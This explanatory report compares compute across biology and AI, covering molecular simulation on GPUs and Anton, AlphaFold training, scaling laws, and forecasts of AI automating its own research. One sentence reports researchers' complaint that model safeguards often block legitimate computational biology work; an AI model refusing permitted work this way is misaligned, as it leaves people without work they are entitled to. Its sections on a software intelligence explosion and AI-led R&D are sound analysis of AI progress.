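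In each step, the program adds up the forces on every atom. Chemical bonds contribute some of them, nearby atoms attract or repel one another, and distant electric charges have a weaker effect that the program can approximate. Newton's laws then give each atom's acceleration, and the program moves the atoms a tiny distance and starts again. A step has to be shorter than the fastest vibrations in the molecule, which take about 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and 2 femtoseconds is a common choice. Some proteins take about a millisecond to fold, so following one requires

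10⁻³ seconds ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) = 5 × 10¹¹ steps.

By a rough count, simulating the whole millisecond takes about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Each atom has about 300 others within the usual cutoff distance of 9 ångströms, so a system of 100,000 atoms has about 15 million such pairs. At around 50 operations per pair, plus the work for distant charges, each step takes about a billion operations. The total is less than a four-thousandth of Evo 2's training compute, and an H100 running at its peak matrix speed could finish it in six days.

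In fact it would take about seven years. The developers of Amber, a leading simulation program, list a speed of 389 simulated nanoseconds a day for one H100 and a system of 90,906 atoms. The force calculations don't reduce to large matrix products, and most of Amber's arithmetic uses 32-bit numbers, so the chip's fastest circuits go unused. The steps also have to run one after another, and at Amber's speed the H100 completes about 2,250 of them a second.

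The American company D. E. Shaw Research built a series of supercomputers called Anton for this one task. *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton* (2009) describes the first, which made simulations of about a millisecond possible, roughly a hundred times longer than before. *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) gives the current model's speed as 100 simulated microseconds a day, with 512 chips and a million atoms. A smaller version, with 64 chips, has been running at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center since April 2025. The table compares them with GPUs, using speeds from Amber, Shaw and Moraes, and the Pittsburgh center's *Request for Proposals for Biomolecular Simulation Time on Anton* (2025).

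| Machine | About 90,000 atoms, per day | Time for 1 millisecond | About 1 million atoms, per day | Time for 1 millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Nvidia H100 | 0.39 microseconds | 7 years | 0.07 microseconds | 39 years |
| One Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card | 0.47 microseconds | 6 years | 0.08 microseconds | 35 years |
| Anton 3, 64 chips | 152 microseconds | 6.6 days | 42 microseconds | 24 days |
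| Anton 3, 512 chips | not given | not given | 100 microseconds | 10 days |

The comparison is inexact because the molecules differ slightly and the Pittsburgh runs used steps of 2.5 femtoseconds, while Amber's standard million-atom test uses steps of 4. Still, the 64-chip Anton is about 400 times as fast as one H100 on the smaller system.

Part of the advantage comes from having more chips, and much of the rest comes from specialised circuits. The Next Platform explained in 2021 that each Anton 3 chip has separate units for nearby pairs of atoms, more distant pairs and chemical bonds, and that its designers limited the precision of each stage of the arithmetic to what the calculation needs. One of the designers said the chip was around 20 times as fast as Nvidia's A100. Anton 3 also benefits from a newer manufacturing process, at 7 nanometres compared with 90 for Anton 1. A single Anton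 3 chip is faster than the 512-chip Anton 1 on most of the systems Anton 1 could handle.

Buying more GPUs does much less for a single simulation, because the chips have to exchange atom positions and forces at every step. In a test in the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Molecular Dynamics Performance Guide* (2026), four H100s ran one simulation at 41% efficiency, doing the work of about 1.6 fully used chips. Eight H100s running another simulation with different software reached 24%, or the work of 1.9 chips. Nvidia reports better results, with one program simulating a million-atom virus 4.5 times as fast on eight H200s as on one. Anton has a milder form of the same problem. With a million atoms, eight times as many chips make it only 2.4 times as fast.

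Separate simulations avoid the problem, and eight chips can run eight of them about as fast as one chip runs one. Researchers therefore often replace a long simulation with many short ones and combine the results statistically. This works well for some questions, but a rare event may need more time than any of the short runs covers.

The table also shows a gaming card beating the H100, which costs many times as much. Amber's developers generally recommend such cards for their price and performance. In *AMBER Molecular Dynamics NVIDIA GPU Benchmarks*, Exxact, which sells these machines, finds the newer B200 very fast but too expensive for simulation alone. Buyers of AI chips pay for matrix circuits, short number formats and fast links, but simulation benefits little from the first two.

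Access to Anton is limited. Researchers at American universities and non-profit institutions can use the Pittsburgh machine for free, but a committee of the National Academies reviews their proposals, and nobody gets more than 9.1 days in a round. That is enough to simulate 1.4 milliseconds of the smaller system in the table or 0.4 milliseconds of the larger. Researchers have used Anton machines there to study how the protein fibres found in Alzheimer's disease grow and why the gene-editing protein Cas12a pauses before it cuts DNA. The force field limits the accuracy of the results, and a longer run doesn't correct errors in it.

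### Predicting protein structure

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's final shape without simulating the motion that leads to it. Its input is the protein's sequence of amino acids, the building blocks that the cell links into a chain. A search program first finds related sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein. The network combines these clues with what it has learned from known proteins, and outputs coordinates for the atoms and an estimate of how accurate each part is. A prediction usually takes minutes on one GPU.

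DeepMind trained the network on 128 TPU v3 cores, which is 64 chips, for about 11 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 1.23 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so at full speed they would have performed

64 × (1.23 × 10¹⁴) × (11 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

According to Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*, large training runs typically reach 30% to 50% of peak, which brings the estimate to between 2.2 and 3.7 × 10²¹. Evo 2 took several hundred times as much compute. The rule of 6 × parameters × tokens would underestimate AlphaFold 2's compute by a factor of more than a thousand, because the network has only 93 million parameters but applies many of them to every pair of amino acids in the protein.

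Training also required known structures, against which the program measured the network's errors. These came from the Protein Data Bank, where researchers have deposited structures since 1971, at first mostly from X-ray crystallography and later from cryo-EM too. DeepMind used structures released up to April 2018, when the archive held about 140,000. At the archive's rough estimate of $100,000 per structure, producing them cost about $14 billion. Renting the TPUs for the final training run would have cost a few tens of thousands of dollars at Google's public prices. DeepMind spent much more than that on failed designs and salaries, but far less than the data cost.

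AlphaFold 2 needed a new design as well as data and compute. The first AlphaFold, in 2018, had almost the same structures to learn from but was far less accurate. The new design let the network also learn from its own confident predictions for about 350,000 further sequences. Those predictions still depended on the experimental structures, because the network had learned to predict structures by training on them.

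Biologists can now look up the predicted structures of over 200 million proteins. The Century of Biology's *On AI Infrastructure in Biology* cites DeepMind's count of more than two million users in 190 countries, and notes that the predictions are still generally less accurate than physical experiments. They save the most effort when a rough shape is enough, or when it gives an experimenter a starting point.

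The compute used to train other biological networks varies enormously. DNABERT, a 2021 model of human DNA, trained for about 25 days on eight gaming cards. Epoch AI estimates that this took 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a twenty-thousandth of Evo 2's training compute. Many teams avoid most of this computation by adapting an existing model. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which surveyed 1,196 models released since September 2024, found that ESM-2 was by far the most common starting point. ESM-2 is a family of protein language models, which learn to predict missing amino acids much as a text model predicts words. It is disputed whether even larger models would serve biologists better.

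### General AI as a research assistant

Biologists also use the large language models (LLMs) behind general chatbots and coding agents. An agent takes in instructions and data files and produces programs, analyses and text. The rule of 2 × parameters × tokens gives the amount of computation it uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and handles a million tokens in an analysis performs about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly the same as the ribosome reconstruction. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their models, so this is only an illustration.

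NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, finds in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) that agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have made computational biology more accessible. A researcher can give general directions, and the agent writes the code, runs it, fixes the errors and operates specialised biological software. Researchers told NTI that the models' safeguards often block legitimate work. OpenAI has built a computational biology test, GeneBench-Pro, with 129 problems in genomics and related fields, according to the newsletter *Five things (July 2, 2026)*.

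Epoch AI found in October 2026 that 17% of biology preprints, papers posted before peer review, acknowledge using LLMs. Abrishami writes in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that this is almost as high as the share that acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Mathematicians seem to have adopted AI faster. The share of maths preprints that acknowledge using it rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August.

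Actual use is probably much higher. Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated LLM use from changes in how often particular words appear. By the end of 2025, 89% of open-access biomedical papers contained more of the vocabulary typical of LLMs than would otherwise be expected. Kobak studied published papers and Abrishami studied preprints, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too wide for this difference to explain much of it. Many authors may see no need to mention help with wording. LLMs were used in 68% of paragraphs in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections, which is consistent with writing being a common use. None of these figures measures how often a model contributed to the science.

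### The machines biologists use

Much of this work runs on laboratories' own workstations or on rented servers. Drug companies have recently begun to buy larger machines, and The Century of Biology names Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk, GSK and AstraZeneca among them. The table lists the sizes operators announced for five systems between 2024 and early 2026, and compares each system with SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. It counts a Blackwell chip as 2.3 H100s, based on 16-bit speed.

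| Operator and system | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion, BioHive-2 (United States) | 504 H100 | 504 | 0.03% |
| Danish Centre for AI Innovation, Gefion | 1,528 H100 | 1,528 | 0.1% |
| Eli Lilly, LillyPod (United States) | 1,016 B300 | about 2,300 | 0.15% |
| University of Bristol, Isambard-AI (United Kingdom) | 5,448 GH200 | 5,448 | 0.4% |
| Roche, several sites and rented capacity | over 3,500 Blackwell | about 8,000 | 0.5% |

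Together they have a little over 1% of the capacity of Colossus 2, and biologists share that 1% with other users. The British government paid for Isambard-AI as a national machine for AI research of every kind. Gefion, which the Novo Nordisk Foundation helped fund, also serves companies and researchers in other fields. Biohub, the research organisation founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, plans to have 10,000 GPUs by 2028, a small fraction of what the largest AI sites hold today.

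These machines are large relative to the models biologists have trained so far. At 35% utilisation, Lilly's could do the amount of computation used to train AlphaFold 2 in about an hour, and the amount used to train Evo 2 in about a month. It could run a thousand separate molecular simulations at once, but it would take years to simulate one millisecond of a single protein's motion.

Spending on biology and AI differs as widely as capacity does. The Century of Biology estimates that laboratories and clinics worldwide spend about $10 billion a year on high-throughput sequencing. Anthropic alone spent nearly that much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

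## The view that compute sets the pace of AI

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in a single quarter, which makes sense if more compute reliably produces better AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument that it does. He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

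Sutton argues that because the computation researchers have hardly changes during a typical project, the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and a few years later a simpler method that can use far more of it usually works better. In chess, many researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of strategy, but Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, relied mainly on searching through some 200 million positions a second. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The general methods that kept succeeding were search, which tries many possibilities, and learning, which finds patterns in data.

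DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts this history but asks how many other problems resemble search and learning closely enough for the lesson to apply. Chess and Go have exact rules, so a program can play itself millions of times and get a clear result each time. Sutton also gave no figure for how much a given amount of extra compute should help, though researchers supplied one for language models within a year.

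### The scaling laws

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Researchers then test it on text it has never seen. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the results (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). This average is the pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity. A token that the model gave a 50% chance contributes 0.69, and one that it gave a 90% chance contributes 0.11, so a lower loss is better.

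In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss followed a simple formula for each of three inputs (model size, dataset size and training compute) when the other two were plentiful.

| Scarce input | Loss | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
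| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076 | 16% lower |
| Training tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095 | 20% lower |
| Compute in FLOP (C) | (2.7 × 10²⁸ ÷ C)^0.050 | 11% lower |

The last row shows that the loss falls slowly, with ten times the compute multiplying it by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Still, the trend held across many orders of magnitude, and the design of the network made surprisingly little difference. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Many readers concluded that a developer could make progress by buying more compute.

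The formulas couldn't hold forever, because they treat all of the loss as reducible. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor above zero. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their equations would contradict each other at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. The contradiction came from their recipe for spending compute, which put most of any increase into larger models and little into more data.

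Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and arrived at a different recipe. Given ten times the compute, the earlier team would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann's team would increase both about 3.2-fold. One reason for the disagreement is technical. A training program should make smaller and smaller adjustments as a run nears its end, but the earlier team had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less data look worse than it needed to. The new formula also included a floor:

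**L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β**

E is the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from limited data. These two terms make up the reducible loss.

DeepMind tested the recipe by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. The table uses the constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the original data and refitted the formula. The constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

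| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total loss, including the floor | 2.000 | 1.974 |
| Score on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |

By this formula, ten times the compute, divided well between model size and training data, cuts the reducible loss by about a third. This cut is less than 3% of Chinchilla's total loss, because most of that loss cannot be reduced.

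Developers have since used far more compute than the amount at which Kaplan's team expected its equations to fail. Our World in Data estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took about a thousand times that amount. OpenAI's newest base models, which have only been pretrained, still predict text better than their predecessors.

### Why small falls in loss can matter

By the formula, Chinchilla's total loss was only about 1.3% lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla gave about a fifth fewer wrong answers on MMLU. Part of that gain may come from other changes DeepMind made, such as a better training algorithm, but one would expect this kind of mismatch between loss and test scores.

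The floor is one reason. Kaplan and colleagues imagine adding a string of random tokens to every passage. This would raise every model's loss by the same amount and make the differences between models look small, though the models would be exactly as good as before. A model's distance from the floor is what matters, but nobody knows exactly where the floor lies for real text.

Averaging over all tokens also hides improvement. Most tokens, such as the second half of a common word, are easy for even a weak model to predict. The few hard ones may include the result of a calculation or the key step of a proof, and a model can get much better at predicting these while the average barely changes.

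Long tasks magnify small differences in accuracy. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts. At 99.5%, it succeeds in 61%.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models on a fixed sample of the company's code (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. At about 0.76, or 47%, models began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years. The scaling laws predicted none of these abilities. They relate compute to loss, and developers have had to discover afterwards what a model can do at a given loss.

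### Compute after pretraining

By late 2024, headlines were announcing that scaling was dead. When OpenAI released the unusually large GPT-4.5 in February 2025, many people found it disappointing, which seemed to confirm the headlines, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI's data partly support the headlines. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, from early 2023, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

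Yet the models had become much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, the company's later reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general measure of ability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

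People who think compute sets the pace reply that reinforcement learning is another way to use compute, since the model has to write many attempts at each problem. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer. Writing 10,000 tokens of working takes about 100 times as much as writing a 100-token answer. Developers need compute for experiments to find better methods, too.

Epoch AI describes the history of AI as "dominated by scale." It finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

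The timing supports the compute view only weakly. Progress sped up on three of the four measures of ability that Epoch AI examined, at around the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and longer reasoning. Epoch AI points out that these changes came within the same few months, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, did not speed up. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks like that. Extra compute seems to have helped most on the tasks developers chose to apply it to, and that choice is a matter of method.

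### What happens if compute growth slows

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown five-fold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The cost of training rose 3.5-fold a year, so the computation bought per dollar rose only about 1.4-fold a year. This weakens Sutton's explanation, which relied on cheaper computation. Recent growth has come mostly from larger budgets, which can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long.

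If compute sets the pace, AI should then improve more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate by how much. They measure ability by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours and 50 minutes, for example, according to an interview in AXRP's *47* (January 2026).

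Between 2019 and 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, extrapolates this trend. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. Eight doublings would take a little under five years and raise the horizon to 166 hours, about one month of work.

Whitfill and his co-authors replace this extrapolation with a model built on two assumptions. The first is that the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, M. The second is that methods improve through experiments:

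**yearly improvement in M ∝ M^(1−b) × X^a**

Here X is experiment compute. A larger a means that extra experiments help more, and a larger b means that ideas get harder to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by M gives the growth rate of methods, which is proportional to X^a ÷ M^b. This rate can stay constant only if M^b grows as fast as X^a, so in the long run methods grow at a ÷ b times the rate of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute grow together, then

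**growth of time horizon = g × (1 + a ÷ b) × growth of compute,**

where g measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and all growth rates are logarithmic.

The paper gives values of about 0.45 for g and 0.95 for a ÷ b, so the multiplier is about 0.89. If compute quadruples every year, the time horizon doubles about every seven months, which is close to the historical rate. If compute only doubles every year, the time horizon takes about 14 months to double. In this model, a slowdown in compute slows progress in two ways, because both training runs and the experiments that improve methods grow more slowly.

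Whitfill and colleagues base their main forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they expect it seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

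The team tested the first assumption on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but use nearly the same methods. Time horizon rose with compute along a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. If that levelling is real, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would come seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model has a smaller effect, as halving compute growth would then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

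The forecast depends much more on the second assumption, which the comparison of Llama and Qwen models can't test. In the main model, only experiment compute improves methods, and researchers, whether human or AI, make no difference. Whitfill's team acknowledges that this rules out AI systems speeding up their own development on existing chips. The forecast dates therefore assume that compute is the bottleneck and can't be used as evidence that it is. METR's original paper expected a milder effect, with limits on compute slowing the growth of time horizons "somewhat". More investment in methods would make up part of the loss, and automated research could speed growth up.

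### Could anything else have worked?

More compute has helped in nearly every period for which there are data, but that doesn't show that AI needed it to improve. A scaling law shows how the loss falls when developers add compute and keep their methods the same, so it can't show how much a better method would lower the loss at every level of compute.

Chinchilla doesn't fit the compute view neatly, even though it comes from one of the view's founding papers. It beat Gopher on equal compute because DeepMind had learned to divide that compute better between model size and training data. By the refitted formula, a team that stayed with 300 billion tokens would have needed a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters, and eight times the compute, to match Chinchilla's loss. The 2020 study has a similar example in its comparison of transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models,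 with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTMs did about as well near the start of a passage but fell behind later because they made poorer use of the earlier text. The choice between the two designs matters much more than the number of layers in a transformer.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised this kind of objection in *A Better Lesson*, published within days of Sutton's essay. Image recognition was a favourite example of the success of learning with massive computation, but Brooks observed that people had designed the networks' structure so that they would recognise an object wherever it appeared in the picture. People were still supplying knowledge, but through the design of the network instead of the rules of the program.

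The usual reply is that the methods which lasted were the ones that let developers use more compute. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* makes this argument about much of the progress in AI research. Transformers are a good example because they process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which keeps thousands of arithmetic units busy, while an LSTM has to process them one after another. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems is another example. Some methods may also help only in large training runs, so a researcher with few chips might never have noticed that they worked. Epoch AI suggests that a handful of these methods account for much of the measured gain in efficiency.

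OpenAI's recent history is consistent with either side. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests an explanation that doesn't depend on AI systems doing the research. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research to a large amount of unused computing capacity. If so, the jump needed both the chips and the research, and the chips alone had produced little while OpenAI could not use them well. The sample of code behind these figures is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement,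 though Mowshowitz doubts it.

The reply about scalable methods is a good argument that compute was necessary. To support the stronger claim, that methods can improve only as fast as compute grows, we would need a period when compute stopped growing and progress stopped too. The closest example is the years of flat pretraining loss at OpenAI, but it doesn't count because compute for reinforcement learning and inference was rising throughout.

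## The view that better methods and automated research set the pace

Some researchers expect that methods would keep improving quickly even if compute stopped growing, and that AI systems will soon do most of the work of improving them.

Part of their case is that good ideas and better data can save a great deal of compute. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft trained phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 7 billion tokens of carefully filtered code and textbook-style lessons. It solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. StarCoder, an open model with 12 times as many parameters and about 140 times as much training text, solved 33.6%. The comparison somewhat overstates the savings, because some of the lessons were written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which itself took a lot of compute to train. Still, the final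 training of phi-1 took four days on eight A100 chips.

People came up with these ideas, and good researchers are scarce. If AI systems could generate and test such ideas, the supply of researchers would depend on how well the software runs.

### The feedback loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, that this could lead to a software intelligence explosion. They mean AI progress that keeps accelerating because AI systems improve AI software, even if nobody adds any chips. The loop has four steps:

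1. A company puts its best model to work on AI research, where it writes training software, designs experiments and interprets the results.
2. The research produces methods that need less compute to reach the same performance.
3. The company uses these methods to train a better model on the chips it already has, and to run more copies of it.
4. The larger and more capable workforce of AI researchers finds the next improvements sooner.

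Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 copies of a model as researchers. A method that halves the operations needed for each token lets the same chips run 20,000, and the company can install the new software in a day. To get the extra copies with hardware, it would have to double its chips, which could mean building another data centre.

### When the loop speeds up

Whether the loop accelerates depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work a company gets from each unit of compute, and let L be the amount of research labour. A standard model from the economics of growth gives

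**growth rate of A ∝ L^λ × A^(−β).**

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. A larger β means each advance makes the next one harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues' equation for methods has the same form, but with experiment compute in place of labour.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it on a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A gives

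**growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β).**

Growth speeds up if the ratio r = λ ÷ β is above 1, because extra AI labour more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the research, and slows down if r is below 1. With β = 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the one before | 1.23 | 1 | 0.87 |
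| Length of the tenth doubling | 39 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| Time for ten doublings, about a 1,000-fold gain | 15 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |

Taken literally, the last column leads to infinite efficiency in just under four years. That is impossible, so a real acceleration would have to stop at some limit on software efficiency. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, add such a limit to the model, along with the jump in speed when AI first takes over the research. They think the explosion is about 60% likely to compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% likely to compress more than ten.

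### Estimating r

If research labour grows at a steady rate, the model implies that efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. Researchers can therefore estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of a program's efficiency by the growth rate of the labour that went into it. If efficiency doubled every 20 months and labour every 24, r would be 24 ÷ 20, or 1.2.

The result depends heavily on how researchers measure effort. They might count staff, papers or money, which grow at different rates. If effort in this example had doubled every 14 months, r would be 0.7, and the forecast would change from acceleration to slowdown.

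The Forethought papers rely heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024 for several kinds of software. The estimate of r was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1, with wide margins of error, for computer vision. A chess program may be a poor guide to language models, and measures of efficiency leave out some of the value of new abilities. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range each doubling takes about 50% longer than the one before, and at the top it takes a sixth as long, so the historical data can't settle whether the loop would accelerate.

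### How much research AI already does

The loop also needs AI systems that can do research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. It at least collaborated on over 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

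Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Claude was therefore rating its own contribution, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the ratings.

Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Suppose the 26% refers to working time, and Claude finishes those tasks instantly while all the others take as long as before. Research would then go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger gain would have to come from the tasks that people and Claude share.

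Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's amended securities filing. In the third quarter, engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had put the second-quarter figure for the typical engineer at 8 times, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. The two figures may count code differently, so the jump between them is hard to interpret.

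In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated how much the 8-fold increase in code could raise research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work matter equally, eight times as much code multiplies their output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI mainly speeds up less important code, the multiplier falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI-written code may also be more than twice as long as a person's code for the same function. At twice the length, the real increase in code would be fourfold and output would double.

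Asking researchers directly also has problems. Anthropic staff say informally that internal models now make them about 12 times as productive. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May and criticised its small sample and how it framed its questions. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people have not necessarily become better at estimating their effect.

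### An outside assessment

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on computing, staffing and benchmarks. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

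The published measurement behind this view is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up.

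Readers can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The estimate that AI caused most of the speed-up is therefore a judgement, though one informed by the unpublished evidence.

If overall progress doubled in speed, researchers themselves would have sped up much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress depends on both training compute and methods, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Methods in turn depend on both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and experiment compute doesn't speed up, the gain in labour has to be the square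 of the gain in methods. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra puts the gain in labour at about 4 to 9 times.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to around 10. This is close to the 12 that staff report, but the agreement is weak support for either number because a different assumption about the importance of experiments would change Cotra's result several-fold.

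### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

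Three months earlier, even the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment, from which the group infers that AI now progresses 1.7 times as fast as it used to. One way to get this number is to take 80% of the extra speed in METR's estimate, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7. In August, the group's models had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

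The group compared several methods of forecasting the new date:

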